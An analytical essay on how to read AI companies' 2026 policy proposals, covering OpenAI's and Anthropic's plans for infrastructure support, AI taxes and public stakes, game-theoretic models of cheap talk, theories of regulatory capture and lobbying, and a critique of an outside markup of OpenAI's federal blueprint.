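The Blueprint proposed that the federal government support infrastructure through purchase commitments and credit enhancements. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy what a project will produce, such as electricity. A credit enhancement, such as a loan guarantee, shifts part of the lender's risk to the government. OpenAI argued that private markets alone might not pay for all the infrastructure that AI needs.

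Suppose a firm borrows $1.5 billion to build a power plant for a data centre, and a federal guarantee reduces its interest rate from 8% to 6%. The firm saves $30 million a year, and the AI company that uses the data centre probably gets cheaper power. If demand for AI holds up, taxpayers pay little or nothing. Taxpayers cover the lender's loss if the data centre closes early and nobody else will buy the electricity at a similar price. The public would get construction jobs and more generating capacity in return, but most of the profit would be private if the project succeeded.

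A government could balance this by charging a fee or taking a share of the profits. OpenAI mentioned neither and set no limit on the cost. It wrote that the country would regard the new infrastructure as "strategic national assets", but did not say who would own it. The case for public help is also much stronger for a transmission line than for a plant that supplies one data centre. A transmission line serves many users, and no single company can collect the whole benefit, so private investors may build too few.

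OpenAI's claim about a shortage of private money has become less plausible. In the same paper, OpenAI said that $175 billion was already waiting to be invested in AI projects. Between March and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised about $268 billion from investors in the three share sales described above. Private money for power lines may still be hard to find, since they pay back slowly and depend on permits, but it is hard to argue that investors in general are unwilling to fund AI.

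By April 2026 OpenAI had added a commitment to the public that data centres should pay their own energy costs and bring in local tax revenue, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. OpenAI's paper also suggested investment credits and subsidies for expanding the power supply. Even if data centres paid their entire electricity bills and households avoided higher power prices, those households could still subsidise the plants through their taxes.

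### Taxes on the returns from AI

OpenAI also suggested that governments tax companies like itself more. According to CFO Dive, it argued that AI could erode the tax base for programmes such as Social Security and Medicaid. These rely heavily on taxes on wages, and AI may shift income from wages to profits. Anthropic makes a similar argument and notes that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital. OpenAI wrote that policymakers "could" raise taxes on top capital gains, corporate income or sustained AI-driven returns, and explore taxes related to automated labour. Fortune (2026) presented this more strongly, as Altman's wish to tax AI's winners.

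These taxes would affect OpenAI in different ways. A higher corporate income tax rate would reach Google, Microsoft and Meta well before a developer that is still losing money, because a company without taxable profits pays no corporate income tax and can usually set past losses against some of its later profits. A tax on capital gains would fall on founders, employees and investors when they sold their shares. OpenAI itself would not pay it, though investors might offer the company less money.

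A tax on automation could reduce AI companies' sales. For example, an employer that replaced an $80,000 job with $20,000 of AI services would save $60,000. A $12,000 tax, roughly what the government had collected in payroll taxes on that job, would reduce the saving to $48,000. This employer would probably still automate, but one with a smaller saving might not, and the AI company would lose a customer.

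Anthropic's list of options for extreme unemployment includes a levy on AI use, measured by computing, revenue or tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). A levy on revenue would be the hardest of these taxes for a loss-making developer to avoid. Anthropic stated in May that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. A 3% levy on that would cost it about $1.4 billion a year, even if it made no profit, unless it passed the levy on to customers. Anthropic therefore listed a tax that would hurt its own finances, but only for a level of unemployment that may never occur.

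Such a company could more easily pay in shares. OpenAI left open how to fund its public wealth fund, but Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, recalled Altman's earlier suggestion that companies above a certain valuation pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. At OpenAI's March valuation, that would be about $21 billion a year. The company would not need cash for this, but its existing shareholders would own a little less of it every year.

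The idea became more concrete in the summer, when politicians took an interest. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 June that Trump would meet AI companies about giving Americans equity, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50% stake. No legal mechanism existed for either plan. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the US government a 5% stake. A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $43 billion, and a 50% stake about $426 billion. The 5% offer may be generous, or a cheap way to avoid a larger demand.

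*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised the further problem that the government would own shares in companies it regulates. Blocking a dangerous model would also reduce the value of the public's investment. A fund that paid cash to every citizen would give voters the same conflict of interest.

### The evidence in the papers

The Blueprint contains very little economic evidence. OpenAI named no economist and did not estimate what its proposals would cost. In the chapter on infrastructure, it promised tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs and repeated the $175 billion estimate. The chapter's only link is to another OpenAI paper. In its warning about China, OpenAI also assumed that investors have only two places to put their money. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI (2025) claimed that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure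 could bring more than 5% in additional growth, and attributed the figure to an "internal analysis".

Anthropic did much better. Only three of the 30 footnotes in its framework cite the company's own research, and the framework reports findings that weaken its case. American evidence suggests that wage insurance raises employment enough to pay for itself, but Anthropic adds that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It also warns that credits for keeping staff can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud, and says government retraining has a mixed record. An earlier Anthropic paper credited ideas to outsiders, including the think tank American Compass and Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center.

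Anthropic's framework does not estimate what universal accounts or longer unemployment benefits would cost, so a legislator could not use it to compare them with other uses of the money. Anthropic acknowledged that it needed more evidence on which measures might work when it announced a new research fund. It committed $200 million to the fund, though Fortune (2026) found few details at the time. OpenAI's pilot programme offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

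### Critics and defenders

Most of the published criticism concerns OpenAI's April paper. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) called it marketing copy dressed as policy. He thought the section on helping workers start AI-powered businesses, which gave no role to state or federal government, read like a product pitch. He also objected that OpenAI cited poor communities when it asked for wider access to AI, then turned straight to energy expansion, although those communities bear the most direct burdens of data centres. He argued that the wealth fund would enrol every citizen in an AI mutual fund and tie social programmes to the industry's success.

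The last objection is the strongest. If the fund held mainly AI shares, its payments could fall in a crash, just when people needed them. OpenAI proposed a diversified fund that would also invest in companies that use AI, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, collected reactions from policy specialists. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that such fundamental changes would not happen without heavy political work. Absent that work, he wrote, OpenAI's paper was a communications exercise to "provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He wanted the industry to use its lobbying skill and political money to advance the agenda. His criticism concerns OpenAI's conduct, so the company could answer it by campaigning for the taxes and benefits it described.

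Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, said senators had heard most of these ideas in nine AI forums in 2023 and 2024. She thought the ideas were reasonable but lacked mechanisms for carrying them out, but she gave OpenAI credit for putting them on paper and recognising that American safety nets were falling behind.

Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, defended the paper more warmly. He shared the suspicion that a technology company will serve itself, but he found the proposals more comprehensive than anything from Congress or either party and wanted politicians to turn them into policy that served the general interest. The blog Data Leverage also praised many of the ideas and expressed hope that AI researchers would take them up. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that most governments still treated AI as a technology problem when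 it was a structural economic change. She said that OpenAI, which had started the discussion, also had the most at stake in it, and that others should make sure it did not decide the outcome.

Some economists without AI products to sell were already working on the subject. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) wrote *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* for a June conference on the future of public finance. Anthropic took its argument about labour and capital taxes from outside research. The companies brought these existing questions to many more readers.

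Schmalbach, a software developer, wrote on a personal blog that the staged response in Anthropic's framework sounded responsible and also protected the company's business. That is a fair description of several clauses. Public support for displaced workers makes it easier for Anthropic to sell products that displace them, though the workers would still be better off with the support.

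## What theory says about advice from an interested party

Readers of a company policy paper usually know less about AI than the company does, and may want different rules. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what other people do, have worked out how much such readers can still learn. They call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Most recommendations in company papers nearly fit this definition. For example, publishing a call for annual audits costs a company very little, and no test can prove that annual audits are the right policy.

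The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver knows how their interests differ and allows for it. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender then reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The receiver can expect to do better when the two sides' interests are closer.

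### A worked example

Suppose the right strictness for a safety rule is a number between 0 (no rule) and 1 (the strictest rule), with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the number. The policymaker wants the rule to match it, and the company wants a rule 0.1 laxer. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants. If the right value is 0.8 and the policymaker sets the rule at 0.8, the policymaker loses nothing and the company loses 0.01.

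The policymaker can't trust an exact figure. If the policymaker believed the company's number, the company would report 0.7 when it knew the answer was 0.8. A policymaker who expected this would add 0.1, so the company would subtract 0.2 instead, and soon the policymaker would learn nothing from the numbers.

A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose the company says only "light" or "strict", and the policymaker takes these to mean a value below or above some cut-off, *c*. The policymaker's best choice is the middle of the range, which is *c*/2 after "light" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "strict". The company will respect the cut-off only if it is indifferent between the two messages when the right value is exactly *c*. At that point it wants a rule of *c* − 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two rules on offer:

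*c* − 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = ¼ + *c*/2

The solution is *c* = 0.7. The policymaker sets 0.35 after "light" and 0.85 after "strict". If the right value is 0.75, the company prefers 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35. It truthfully says "strict", although it dislikes strict rules, because 0.35 is too lax even for the company.

With no message, the policymaker would set 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two messages, the expected loss is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. The company's expected loss also falls, from about 0.093 to 0.041, which gives it a reason to keep its messages meaningful. But if policymakers ignored everything companies said, companies would have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the policymakers would be right to ignore them.

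A third message would not work here. For the company to stay honest, each range must be shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Ranges of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy this, but three ranges could add up to 1 only if the top one had a negative length. With a bias of 0.05, three messages are possible and the policymaker's expected loss drops to about 0.016. A larger bias raises the cut-off, which reaches 1 when the bias is 0.25. The company would then say "light" whatever it knew, so the policymaker would learn nothing.

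Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof. A laboratory test, *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, supports the broad pattern that messages become less informative as the players' preferences diverge, though the players did not behave exactly as the model's best outcome requires.

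### When a company asks for strict rules

In the example, a request for a strict rule is more useful than a request for a light one because it narrows the right value to a range of 0.3 rather than 0.7. Courts similarly take a statement against interest more seriously because people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless those things are true. By this reasoning, a policymaker should pay close attention when a company that would suffer from audits asks for them.

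Strict rules can also help a company, if they hurt its rivals more. Suppose the company wants a rule 0.1 stricter than the right one. The same calculation puts the cut-off at 0.3, and "strict" becomes the vaguer message:

| | Company wants a rule 0.1 laxer | Company wants a rule 0.1 stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off between the messages | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| How often the company says "strict" | 30% of the time | 70% of the time |
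| Rule after "light" | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Rule after "strict" | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Policymaker's expected loss after "strict" | 0.0075 | 0.041 |

A policymaker may also get the direction of the bias wrong. Suppose the company wants a stricter rule, but the policymaker thinks it wants a laxer one and sets the rule at 0.35 or 0.85, depending on the advice. A company that knows this will say "strict" whenever the right value is above 0.5. On average the rule will be 0.1 too strict, as the company wanted. In this example the policymaker's expected loss is still 0.031, but the company's falls from 0.041 to 0.021.

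Audits show how hard it can be to work out the direction of a company's bias. Suppose an outside audit costs $10 million a year, whatever the developer's size. That is about 0.02% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026, but 2% of the revenue of a rival that earns $500 million. A fixed cost therefore favours large companies. But Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt many of the firms that the cost would hurt most, and its suggested revenue cut-off has risen since 2025. A company that mainly wanted to burden start-ups would have asked for a lower cut-off.

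The thresholds don't distinguish among the largest developers, which would all have to comply. The burden on each depends on how much it would have to change its practices. A company that already runs extensive tests and writes long risk reports would lose little from a law that required them, while one that releases models quickly would lose more. Karpf's complaint that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow concerns the direction of the company's bias. Anthropic's suggestion that an agency might block a release is more clearly against its interest, because a ban on its newest model would cost it sales. But Anthropic also proposed limits on that power, which reduce its potential losses and so make the suggestion less informative.

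OpenAI holds that developers should make the final decision on a release, and Zuckerberg rejects any review before release. The companies may be right, but a policymaker would expect these "light" messages from companies biased toward lax regulation, so the messages are weak evidence.

Real proposals also have several parts, not just one as in the model. OpenAI, for example, asked for mandatory testing together with federal preemption. A company might support a fairly strict federal law because it would replace even stricter state laws, so a policymaker should compare the whole package with the rules that would otherwise apply. The model also assumes that the company knows the right answer, but an honest company can be wrong, and adjusting for its bias won't correct the error.

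### Regulation that an industry wants

For more than fifty years, economists have studied why companies seek regulation. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries generally "acquire" regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can do, and Stigler identified four ways an industry can profit from this power. The industry can ask for money, limits on new competitors, action against substitutes or in support of complementary products, and price controls.

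Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to limit new competitors, because these would otherwise take a share of whatever the state provided. His example was American oil refiners. Import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new firm. He also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

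To test the theory, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farms had more of them, where railway journeys were longer (so that trucks were less of a threat), and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. It is hard to find a road-safety reason for this difference. The general pattern is less conclusive, because a state acting only in the public interest would also allow heavier trucks on better roads.

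The theory predicts that established AI developers will ask for subsidies and for rules that keep newcomers out. The licences that Altman and Microsoft proposed in 2023 fit this prediction well. So does OpenAI's request for public guarantees for power plants, which resembles the airlines' support for airport subsidies. The 2026 proposals fit less well, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks for licences. Anthropic's exemption for smaller developers is only weak evidence against the theory, because Stigler expected politicians to favour small firms even in rules that an industry wanted. He found that the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

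A better test would follow what happens after a law passes. If Stigler was right, fewer new developers should reach the size at which the law applies, and those already above it should become more profitable. Researchers would have to separate the law's effect from that of rising computing costs, which also keep newcomers out.

Amodei has also called for companies to agree on limits to their rate of progress. Stigler thought that even a protected industry would often want a public body to keep its prices up, because firms struggle to do this on their own. An agreement to improve products more slowly could reduce competition in a similar way. It could also prevent a disaster, and a theory of who profits from a rule can't show whether the danger is real.

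People now closely associate Stigler's article with "regulatory capture", but he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A critique in ProMarket objects that he treated regulators as either wholly subservient to business or untouched by it, and did not separate legislators from agencies. This is a weakness for studying company papers, because a company could get its way on audits and lose on preemption. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) applies the related term "rent-seeking" to AI companies. Rent-seeking means making money through political or legal manipulation at the expense of society. The paper briefly mentions lobbying, control of training data and patents, but does not test the claim.

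Stigler was writing about material benefits. Engstrom (2013) contrasts that view with "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry persuades regulators to think as it does. A policy paper seems well suited to this, because it supplies definitions and categories that officials may keep using after forgetting where they came from. Finding company terms in official documents would not be enough to show capture, because officials also borrow terms simply because they are useful.

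### Help for legislators who already agree

Crawford and Sobel's receiver needs information to make up her mind, but a legislator who already knows what she wants may mainly lack time. Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) starts from the puzzle that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. If lobbyists were buying votes or changing minds, they should concentrate on the undecided. The sums also looked too small for bribery. One careful study the paper cites estimated that farm groups had won votes on a 1985 farm bill with only $180 in extra contributions.

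"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbying works mostly as a subsidy. Legislators care about many issues and have few staff, whereas a lobbyist specialises in one issue and can offer research, draft amendments, speeches and news of other members' plans. This help makes it easier for legislators to act on the opinions they already hold, without changing those opinions.

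The form of the help affects how much a company gets for its effort. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI. A company gives it a finished analysis that saves 10 hours. If the office divides the saved time as it divides the rest, nine hours will go to other matters and one to AI, raising the total effort on AI to 11 hours. If the company's experts instead work an hour for each hour that the office's staff put into AI, the same 10 hours of help would raise the total to 20. Hall and Deardorff considered this kind of matching grant more realistic, because a lobbyist has to work through a member's office to get anything done.

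A policy paper that anyone can download is more like a finished analysis. It should have more effect when the company's staff also help a legislative office adapt it into a bill.

Hall and Deardorff's theory leads to several predictions that researchers could check:

- Companies will spend most of their lobbying time on their strongest allies, and above all on those who can get things done, such as committee leaders.
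- The wording of a company paper will appear in bills whose sponsors had already supported similar measures.
- These sponsors will do more work on AI after the company helps them, but they won't change how they vote.

The last prediction means that a study of votes alone would miss most of the influence. Hall and Deardorff expected lobbyists to try persuasion only when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. They thought these conditions seldom occurred together.

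Allies also have less reason to mislead each other. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an ally can believe a more precise message because the two sides' interests differ little. Hall and Deardorff add that a lobbyist caught lying can lose access to Congress, and that groups make their aims plain through reports, testimony and press releases. A company's paper may therefore help legislators find a company that wants the same thing they do. But two allies who agree that frontier models need testing may still disagree about who should pay for it, and on that question they again have an incentive to mislead each other.

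This is a fairly favorable account of lobbying. Legislators get to do more of what they already wanted to do, and public interest groups can offer the same help without making campaign contributions. Hall and Deardorff were still troubled by it, because groups with more money can pay for more help, so their causes get more of Congress's attention even if no legislator does anything dishonest. If AI policy works this way, better ethics rules for legislators would do little, and public money for independent research staff might do more.

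### Influence through volume and complexity

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied the agencies that write detailed rules after a legislature passes a law. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and comments have no general length limit. Appeal courts, by comparison, limit the page count and even the font size of lawyers' briefs. Wagner used "information capture" to mean the control a group can gain over rules by supplying far more information than it needs to make its point.

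In the process Wagner described, a well-funded group files large amounts of technical material. Public interest groups can't afford to read it all, and their donors see little reason to pay for work on an obscure issue, so the groups drop out. The agency then has a one-sided record and faces a threat of lawsuits mostly from industry. Its staff may resist on many points, but they will probably give way on some. This can happen even if the staff are neither corrupt nor sympathetic to the industry, and even if the industry doesn't intend to overwhelm them.

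Wagner thought the risk was greatest for technical rules that the public never hears about. A search covering twenty years found that major newspapers mentioned only about 15% of ninety American standards for toxic air pollution. In AI policy, the law on whether a government may block a model would attract plenty of attention, but a later rule on how an evaluator should measure a model's skill in biology might attract almost none, although it could decide whether the government ever blocked one.

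If Wagner's account applies to AI, we would expect companies to file longer and more technical comments than other groups, and public interest groups to participate less as the amount of detail grows. We would also expect final rules to move towards the companies mainly on points that nobody else discussed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that comments alone have this effect in AI policy.

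Company policy papers are a poor example of information capture, since most of them are short enough to read in an hour. A clear public paper may even help, because a small organisation can read and criticise it with little effort. But Wagner also counted secrecy as a burden that one participant can impose on others. An AI company knows how its unreleased models behave, and outsiders can't check a proposal that depends on this knowledge, even when the company explains it briefly.

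### Making a promise believable

One remedy is to replace talk with facts that others can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. If a company can let outsiders confirm its test results and doesn't, policymakers can reasonably suspect that the results are bad. This pushes companies with good results to reveal them, and then companies with middling results, which don't want to be mistaken for the worst.

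A company can also show that it means what it says by doing something that would be too expensive if it didn't. Farrell and Rabin call this signalling, after work by the economist Michael Spence, though they suspect that most information is shared in other ways. A signal works only if it costs an insincere company more than a sincere one. Suppose that hosting outside evaluators costs a careful developer $20 million a year in staff time, and costs a careless one $200 million because the evaluators would expose its problems. If a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to either company, only the careful one will invite the evaluators in. A blog post in favour of evaluators costs both companies the same, so readers can't use it to tell them apart.

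Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators could be a signal of this kind if the evaluators have real access and can publish what they find. Its spending on political campaigns is harder to interpret. Heavy spending to support a law is good evidence that a company wants it to pass, but the company would spend just as willingly on a law that hurt its rivals.

Penalties for false statements can help too, if they are large enough. A $1 million fine would have little effect on a company that earns billions. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) modelled a sender who could use both cheap talk and a second kind of message in which misreporting carried a penalty. As that penalty became small, the model approached ordinary cheap talk.

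Penalties also work better for factual claims and binding commitments than for policy advice. A court could find that a company had lied about completing a test or had broken a binding commitment to publish the results, but it could hardly penalize the company for recommending the wrong law.

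## How company papers are checked without peer review

A court can't punish a company for bad policy advice, so someone has to check the advice for mistakes. Academic reviewers could do part of this work. They would have asked OpenAI where the $175 billion in its Economic Blueprint came from, and asked to see the "internal analysis" behind its later promise of extra growth. They might also have questioned OpenAI's claim in its 2026 blueprint that laws in California, New York and Illinois showed a "meaningful consensus", since those are only three of the fifty states.

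Peer reviewers would probably not have asked whether an agency could hire enough experts to do what OpenAI wanted, or how a court would interpret the clause that overrides state law. A proposal can fail on either point, but scientific journals seldom consult the legislative drafters, officials and lawyers who could answer these questions. Such people check company papers after publication, on their own initiative, and can't require the company to make changes.

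### A markup of OpenAI's blueprint

Fatima Faisal Khan's markup of OpenAI's federal blueprint, published by the Institute for Security and Technology on 18 June 2026, is probably the closest public reading of any company policy paper. Khan reprinted the full text and commented between the clauses on what it would take to make the blueprint work. Most early commentators had asked why OpenAI wrote it.

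OpenAI listed its requirements as if Congress could enact them together, but several depend on things that nobody has built yet. A developer can't properly test a model for loss of control until somebody works out how to measure it, and there are barely any qualified auditors to do the annual audits. But Congress could override state law with one sentence in a statute. If it did that first, California could no longer enforce SB 53, its frontier safety law, and the federal replacement might be years away.

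OpenAI's text ties preemption to a comprehensive federal framework that is already "in place", which is somewhat better than Khan's summary suggests. But a framework could become law long before CAISI can test anything. Congress could close much of the gap by copying SB 53's definitions and penalties into the federal law, which Khan says it is free to do. Companies' existing duties would then continue without a break, and only the new tests would be missing. Congress could also delay preemption until CAISI had completed its first evaluations.

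The scope of preemption is also unclear. OpenAI proposes overriding state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". If a state fined developers whose chatbots helped people commit computer fraud, a developer could argue that the law addressed cyber risk and was therefore preempted, while the state would call it consumer protection. Khan expects years of such disputes unless Congress defines the phrase precisely.

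OpenAI also left "severe risk" undefined, although the duty to test models and the protection of whistleblowers both depend on it. If an engineer lost her job after warning that a model had helped with one step of making a virus, her case might depend on whether one step counts as a severe risk, and a judge could not settle that from the blueprint. "Critical safety incident" is undefined too. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Drafting a definition is easier than getting everyone to accept it, and Anthropic offered one eight days after OpenAI's blueprint came out.

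Khan's criticism of the liability clause is less convincing. OpenAI would preserve accountability for "severe harms", whereas courts usually consider how a company behaved, such as whether it was negligent. Khan concludes that victims of lesser harms would have no recourse, but they could presumably still sue, because OpenAI did not propose to abolish ordinary negligence claims. Khan is right that Congress would have to decide who can sue over severe harms and whether following the federal rules is a defence.

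The choice of measurements could matter more than the definitions. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers to decide how to measure recursive self-improvement, using figures the developers supply. Khan considers this the most durable source of influence in the plan, because the tests determine what a neutral law requires in practice. If the benchmark counted only research projects that AI completed without human help, a laboratory where AI did 95% of the work and people approved the results would score zero.

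Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, and suggests that it publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text. When an American agency changes binding rules, it normally has to give notice, take public comments and explain its reasons. OpenAI did not mention this process, which would protect the public and help companies plan. In the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Abdu and Jacobs make a more general argument about who designs the tests. They say that AI companies describe evaluations in the language of technical standards, and that using these evaluations as a tool of government shifts power in AI policymaking.

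Khan's most serious objection is that CAISI could test a new model but not block its release. Khan calls the result "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). For most risks, Khan thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits are a workable substitute for a veto. They are a poor substitute when the risk is catastrophic, because neither can undo a catastrophe.

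The deadline after which a developer may release a model anyway makes this worse, since companies would face the least scrutiny when CAISI was busiest. Khan estimates that the draft House bill would give CAISI roughly $100 million a year. Running a finished model costs far less than training one, so the money would be tightest for specialists, whom industry pays more, and for secure computing. If CAISI had enough staff for ten evaluations a year and developers submitted 15 models, five could be released without a completed government test, and those might not be the safest. Khan suggests matching the funding to the workload, or giving CAISI a time-limited extension instead of letting the developer release automatically. An extension would help with a temporary backlog, but if CAISI was always short of staff, Congress would face the same choice again when the extension ran out.

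Khan also credited OpenAI with a good deal. The blueprint was among the first comprehensive frameworks from any frontier developer, and keeping a single government censor out of release decisions is a legitimate aim, even though it has a cost in safety. Several provisions could start fairly soon:

| Provision | What Congress could build on | What it would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Companies' published reports; disclosure rules in SB 53 and the EU code of practice | Required contents, timing, and who rules on disputed redactions |
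| Whistleblower protection | Financial laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley; SB 53 | Which disclosures count, and where employees can enforce their rights |
| Ban on unevaluated systems in federal agencies | The government's control over its own purchases | Which evaluations count |
| Incident reporting | A similar duty in the draft House bill | The threshold, the deadline, the recipient and confidentiality |
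| Annual audits | Very few qualified auditors | Common standards, and who chooses the auditor |
| Measuring self-improvement | No accepted method | The method, and who has the final say over it |

Khan asked why OpenAI wanted private assessors. The government accredits private firms to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might be quicker to set up and would not be paid by the developers, but they would need the same scarce experts that Khan fears CAISI can't hire. Khan accepts that a mix of private and government assessors may be reasonable as the number of models grows.

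A reviewer who reads only one document closely can also miss what the company said elsewhere. Khan called OpenAI's narrow definition of safety the most consequential framing choice in the blueprint, because it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. The definition is defensible, because catastrophes are the worst outcome, and it is convenient for a company that sells products to the public. But OpenAI covered lost jobs in its April industrial policy paper and some everyday harms in its policy agenda. Khan's objection still applies to any bill that Congress bases on the blueprint alone.

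Khan announced that Anthropic's framework would be next in the series. The institute does not appear to have published that markup, so the faults found in OpenAI's paper are partly a result of its closer reading. Applying Khan's questions to Anthropic's plan would reveal a problem there too. If Congress formally met Anthropic's stricter condition for preemption before enough evaluators were ready, it could leave the same gap between state and federal law.

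### Rivals and lawyers

OpenAI also asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. Khan reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law. Cybersecurity firms already have such protection, but it mostly covers narrow facts, such as the technical traces of an attack. Developers who share testing methods and release practices come closer to coordinating how their industry operates, and they could use meetings on these topics to agree on when to release models. Khan wants only a narrow set of topics to be permitted.

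Critics raised the issue more forcefully after Amodei called for coordinated pacing in September. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposed their own way to structure safety talks. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a smaller developer that sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published on 13 September, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but accused the largest developers of trying to form a cartel.

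Gomez gave two historical examples. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms whose bond ratings would count under its rules, but it never published criteria for recognising others. Bond issuers paid these firms to rate their bonds. According to Gomez, there were still only three such firms 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that nearly brought down the world economy. In the second example, European carmakers lobbied in 1985 for an antitrust exemption, arguing that cars were so complex and critical to safety that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

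The ratings story is a good warning about evaluators. It suggests that CAISI should publish its criteria for certifying assessors, and that developers should not choose and pay their own assessors, a problem that Anthropic's options of pooled funding and random assignment would deal with. The story is a poor example of a cartel among AI developers, because the bond issuers did not control the ratings business. The carmakers are a closer match for Gomez's charge, since they used safety as a reason to control a market.

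Cohere would gain from weaker rules for companies that challenge its competitors, so it has an interest in making this argument whether or not the larger companies' plan is dangerous. It also has a good reason to look for costs that a large developer would ignore. Khan, who does not sell AI models, had already raised a similar concern about new competitors. OpenAI said its framework should not lock in today's industry structure, but Khan thought the audits and tests would work like a tollbooth for any start-up that reached the frontier. The cost to a start-up would depend on the threshold and on who pays, and OpenAI specified neither.

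Much of the legal commentary concerns Google's plan for an industry-funded regulator, which Google calls a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Pielemeier and colleagues gave the name as "Federal AI Regulation Organization" in their comparison, which shows that outside summaries need checking too. A commentator who analysed the plan in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had already proposed a federally supervised body for AI, modelled on FINRA, in April 2026, two months before Google's paper. This commentator knows the subject well but has a personal stake in how people judge the idea.

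The history of finance suggests that a regulator of this kind may not stay under industry control. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, recounts that private bodies once had more freedom to regulate American securities markets. In 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in their work, Congress expanded the federal commission's authority, letting it review more of their rules and disciplinary decisions, change those rules and enforce the law directly. If FARO developed in the same way, developers would eventually face a strong federal regulator, but perhaps only after FARO had failed at something important. Such a failure could be harder to remedy than one in finance, where investors can sometimes recover their losses, because an engineered virus can't be recalled after its release.

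Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes much the same complaint about Google that Khan made about OpenAI. It argues that Google is both recommending rules and helping to define what counts as an AI problem. For AI below the frontier, Google says the federal government does not need new regimes that duplicate or conflict with existing law. Avoiding such regimes would save businesses from complying with two sets of rules, but it would help the public only if existing law already covers the harm.

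A different legal problem with Anthropic's proposal is how officials would use the power to block a model. Amodei wanted them to act on a third party's assessment, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein compared this with events in June 2026, when the government was already in a dispute over what he called a "standardless export letter", based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. Anthropic was also fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. These disputes make Anthropic's proposed limits on an agency's power look more reasonable, and they give some support to OpenAI's case for keeping release decisions away from the government. They don't show that an agency with clear standards and judicial review would behave the same way.

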